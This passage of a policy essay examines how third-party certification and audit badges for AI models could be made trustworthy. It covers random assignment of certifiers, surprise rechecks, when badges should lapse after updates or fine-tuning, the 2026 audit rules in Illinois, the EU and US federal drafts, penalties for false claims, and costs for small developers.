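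The trial couldn't separate the effects of the four parts. Reported pollution jumped when the trial began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that this part helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors can easily take a higher fee and still report inaccurately if no one rechecks their work, and rechecks do little if plants can still reward lenient auditors with repeat business.

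The trial is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on how they are hired and paid, but weaker evidence that honest audits would make AI models safer. Gujarat's regulator had real power to penalize plants, and about one in ten had lost its water or electricity supply at least once in the year before the trial. A certifier can only withhold a badge, so developers' response will depend on how strongly their customers or a regulator react to a missing badge.

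### Independent auditors with enough access

A model hub could copy much of this. Developers would pay into a fund, and the hub would choose each certifier at random and have a second one recheck a fifth of the models without warning. Buyers could then believe the results, and the added cost would be modest. If a test costs 5,000, rechecking 20 of every 100 models adds 100,000 to a bill of 500,000, so each developer pays 6,000 instead of 5,000.

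Assigning auditors at random would be harder for the largest models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. There are also few frontier developers, so an auditor that offends one may lose much of its income. Choosing randomly between two certifiers offers little protection if both depend on the same three customers.

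Certifiers also need access. A certifier can grade a chat model's answers just by sending it prompts, but needs the developer's help to find out whether the model or a filter blocked a dangerous request. Developers mostly decide how much help to give. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, and that a few days later its chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. She argues that regulators can't rely on companies' good faith for access. She also thinks access isn't enough, because developers still largely decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough.

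The certificate should describe what the certifier examined, not just state that the model is certified. For Heron, that would include the exact version, the languages, any filters in place, the tools the model could use and the date.

### When a badge should lapse

An expiry date is the simplest way to stop an old badge from misleading people, but a certificate for an AI model should also lapse when the model changes in a way that could affect the result. If Larkfield updates Heron every six weeks, a 24-month seal like Know Center's will otherwise still be valid after 17 updates.

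Retraining can make a model riskier, but so can changes that leave its parameters the same. Suppose Larkfield connects Heron to a clinic's appointment system and lets it send messages to patients. A wrong answer that a nurse would have caught before could now cancel a patient's appointment. Removing a filter could also make the old test result irrelevant, even though a check of the model's files would find no difference.

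Some laws already require new tests or reports when an AI system changes. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Vietnam requires independent testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment and again after significant changes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" frontier model, but it lets large developers set their own criteria for when a change is big enough. A certifier that did the same would let its customers decide when they need to pay for recertification.

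Rules that cancelled the badge after every change could also do harm, because Larkfield might put off an urgent safety fix until its next scheduled test. A certifier could avoid this by rerunning a short automatic test after each update, as with the badges on code, and saving the full test for new training, new tools or weaker filters. Meanwhile, the badge could read "version 3.1 tested, version 3.2 awaiting test", which would be accurate and wouldn't punish Larkfield for fixing a fault.

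### A fine-tuned copy of Heron

Downloadable models raise a harder problem because people other than the developer can change them. Suppose Heron has earned a badge for refusing harmful requests. Brightwater, a small company, downloads Heron and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, here 20,000 German conversations between nurses and patients. Brightwater publishes the result under a new name and copies most of Larkfield's model card, including the badge.

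Brightwater's model may well be better for a German clinic than the original, Heron. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. Nobody has tested Brightwater's version, so there is no evidence that the badge, which is accurate for Heron, is also accurate for the copy.

Brightwater knows it changed the model, so it should remove the badge before publishing. But it may forget, or assume that the badge covers all models based on Heron, so the hub should enforce the rule. The hub could require each badge to link to the certifier's record, which would include a digital fingerprint of the tested files. If Brightwater's files didn't match the fingerprint, the hub would replace the badge with a line such as "based on a certified model; this version has not been tested". Larkfield doesn't control Brightwater's page, and it should keep its own badge because Heron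 hasn't changed.

The certifier should decide disputed cases, because it knows what it tested and can forbid others to misuse its mark. Disputes will be common, since changing a single parameter or compressing a model to run on a laptop changes its fingerprint. Some altered copies will behave almost exactly like the original, and a short retest could restore their badges. But leaving the badge up until someone complains would repeat an approach that worked badly for TRUSTe.

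If a recheck shows that Heron never deserved the badge, the certifier should revoke it and publish the reason, and the hub should remove it from Heron's page and correct the line on Brightwater's page. Neither can change the copies that clinics have already downloaded. Unless the hub notifies those users, people who chose Heron because of the badge will probably never learn that it was revoked.

The law will rarely settle such a case, so the rules of the hub and the certifier matter more. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Training on 20,000 conversations would normally use far less. Illinois's audits apply only to very large companies.

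### Who may audit AI in 2026

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must be audited. From January 2028, these larger developers must hire an auditor every year. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

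Under the Illinois act, the developer still chooses the auditor and pays it directly, which is closer to Gujarat's system before the reform than after it. The act doesn't provide for rechecks and, unlike Gujarat's old rules, doesn't require a change of auditor. But it does make developers publish the reports, so journalists and rival experts can look for weak ones.

An Illinois audit examines whether the developer followed the law, including the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. It also won't certify that a model is safe. A company with an undemanding framework could pass, and if it then put an "independently audited" badge on its model card, readers would learn as little about the model from the badge as they would from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

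Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, a much stronger step than withdrawing a badge. Developers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, but Martino Lena objects that the code leaves them much discretion over what to disclose and how to justify it.

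US federal proposals differ on whether auditors should need a licence. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have licensed "independent verification organizations". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would have run the licensing system, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Large developers would have had two audits a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Auditors would have reviewed whether a company's safeguards were adequate as well as whether it followed its own framework, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. That review would have gone further than Illinois does.

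The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that this version would have overridden Illinois's audit rules, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. Two rival proposals would give the government a more direct role. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

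| Scheme | Who checks | Does a private checker need a licence? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | An auditor the developer hires | No | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office | – | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| June draft by Obernolte and Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Yes | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
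| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | – | Discussion draft |
| Know Center seal | Know Center | No | Available to any applicant |

Supporters of private auditing think a market can keep up with AI better than detailed rules can. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the AI policy organisation Fathom calls for competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that the July bill lacked truly independent verification and didn't require companies to record events as they happened. Without such records, an auditor may have to rely on an account the company put together afterwards.

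In a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes the more basic objection that the proposed audits rely on methods that don't exist yet. A licence can show that an auditor is competent and independent, but the auditor still needs a reliable test. The objection is strongest for catastrophic risks. It is weaker for things certifiers can already check, such as which files a developer has released or how often a model refuses a set of harmful prompts.

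### Penalties for false claims

Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission misleading information.

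Neither law is aimed at an ordinary false badge. In Illinois, a "catastrophic" risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If Larkfield invented a badge for safe medical advice, a regulator would probably have to use general consumer protection law. The FTC used that kind of law in 2014 to charge TRUSTe with skipping promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled for $200,000. The case shows that a certifier can be liable for what it claims about its own checking, but it came years after the first missed reviews.

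A penalty deters certifiers only if they think they might be caught. Suppose a certifier can keep a customer worth 50,000 by passing a bad model. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the penalty has to exceed 2.5 million to deter it. If a second certifier rechecks a fifth of all models and always spots a bad one, a penalty of just over 250,000 is enough. Rechecks therefore let a scheme work with fines that a small certifier could pay.

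Edelman suggested making certifiers publish complaints and holding them liable for their worst mistakes if they had been careless. At the time, TRUSTe told users in its own terms not to rely on its certifications. The June federal draft would instead have shielded licensed auditors from liability. There is a reasonable case for some protection, because a single AI disaster could bankrupt any auditor, and few firms would take on the work without it. But a shield that also covers careless audits removes one of the main reasons to be careful. Protecting only auditors who followed a published procedure and kept their evidence would be a better compromise.

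### What small developers can afford

The new audit laws mostly don't apply to small developers. Illinois's audit requirement starts at $500 million in revenue, and the June federal draft would have covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The EU exempts many free, open-source models from some of its documentation rules, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

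But even when the law exempts a small developer, its customers can still require an audit. If a hospital buys only audited models, a volunteer project has to pay for an audit or lose the hospital as a customer. A certificate that costs 20,000 works out to 2 per customer for Larkfield, which has 10,000 customers, and 100 per user for a project with 200 users.

Making checks cheaper by making them weaker would repeat TRUSTe's mistake. BBBOnLine checked applicants for its privacy seal more thoroughly, but it had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed to new applicants. A hub with millions of models can't audit each one thoroughly by hand. It could run a free automatic test on any model whose developer asks for one, and use the common fund to pay for fuller audits of the most downloaded open models.

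Large companies would have to pay more into the fund to cover the rest, which brings back some of the original problem. If Larkfield supplied 40% of the money, the hub would have a strong reason to keep it happy. Random assignment and surprise rechecks would still make it hard for the hub to do Larkfield a favour, as long as the hub published every result and Larkfield's contribution didn't depend on passing.
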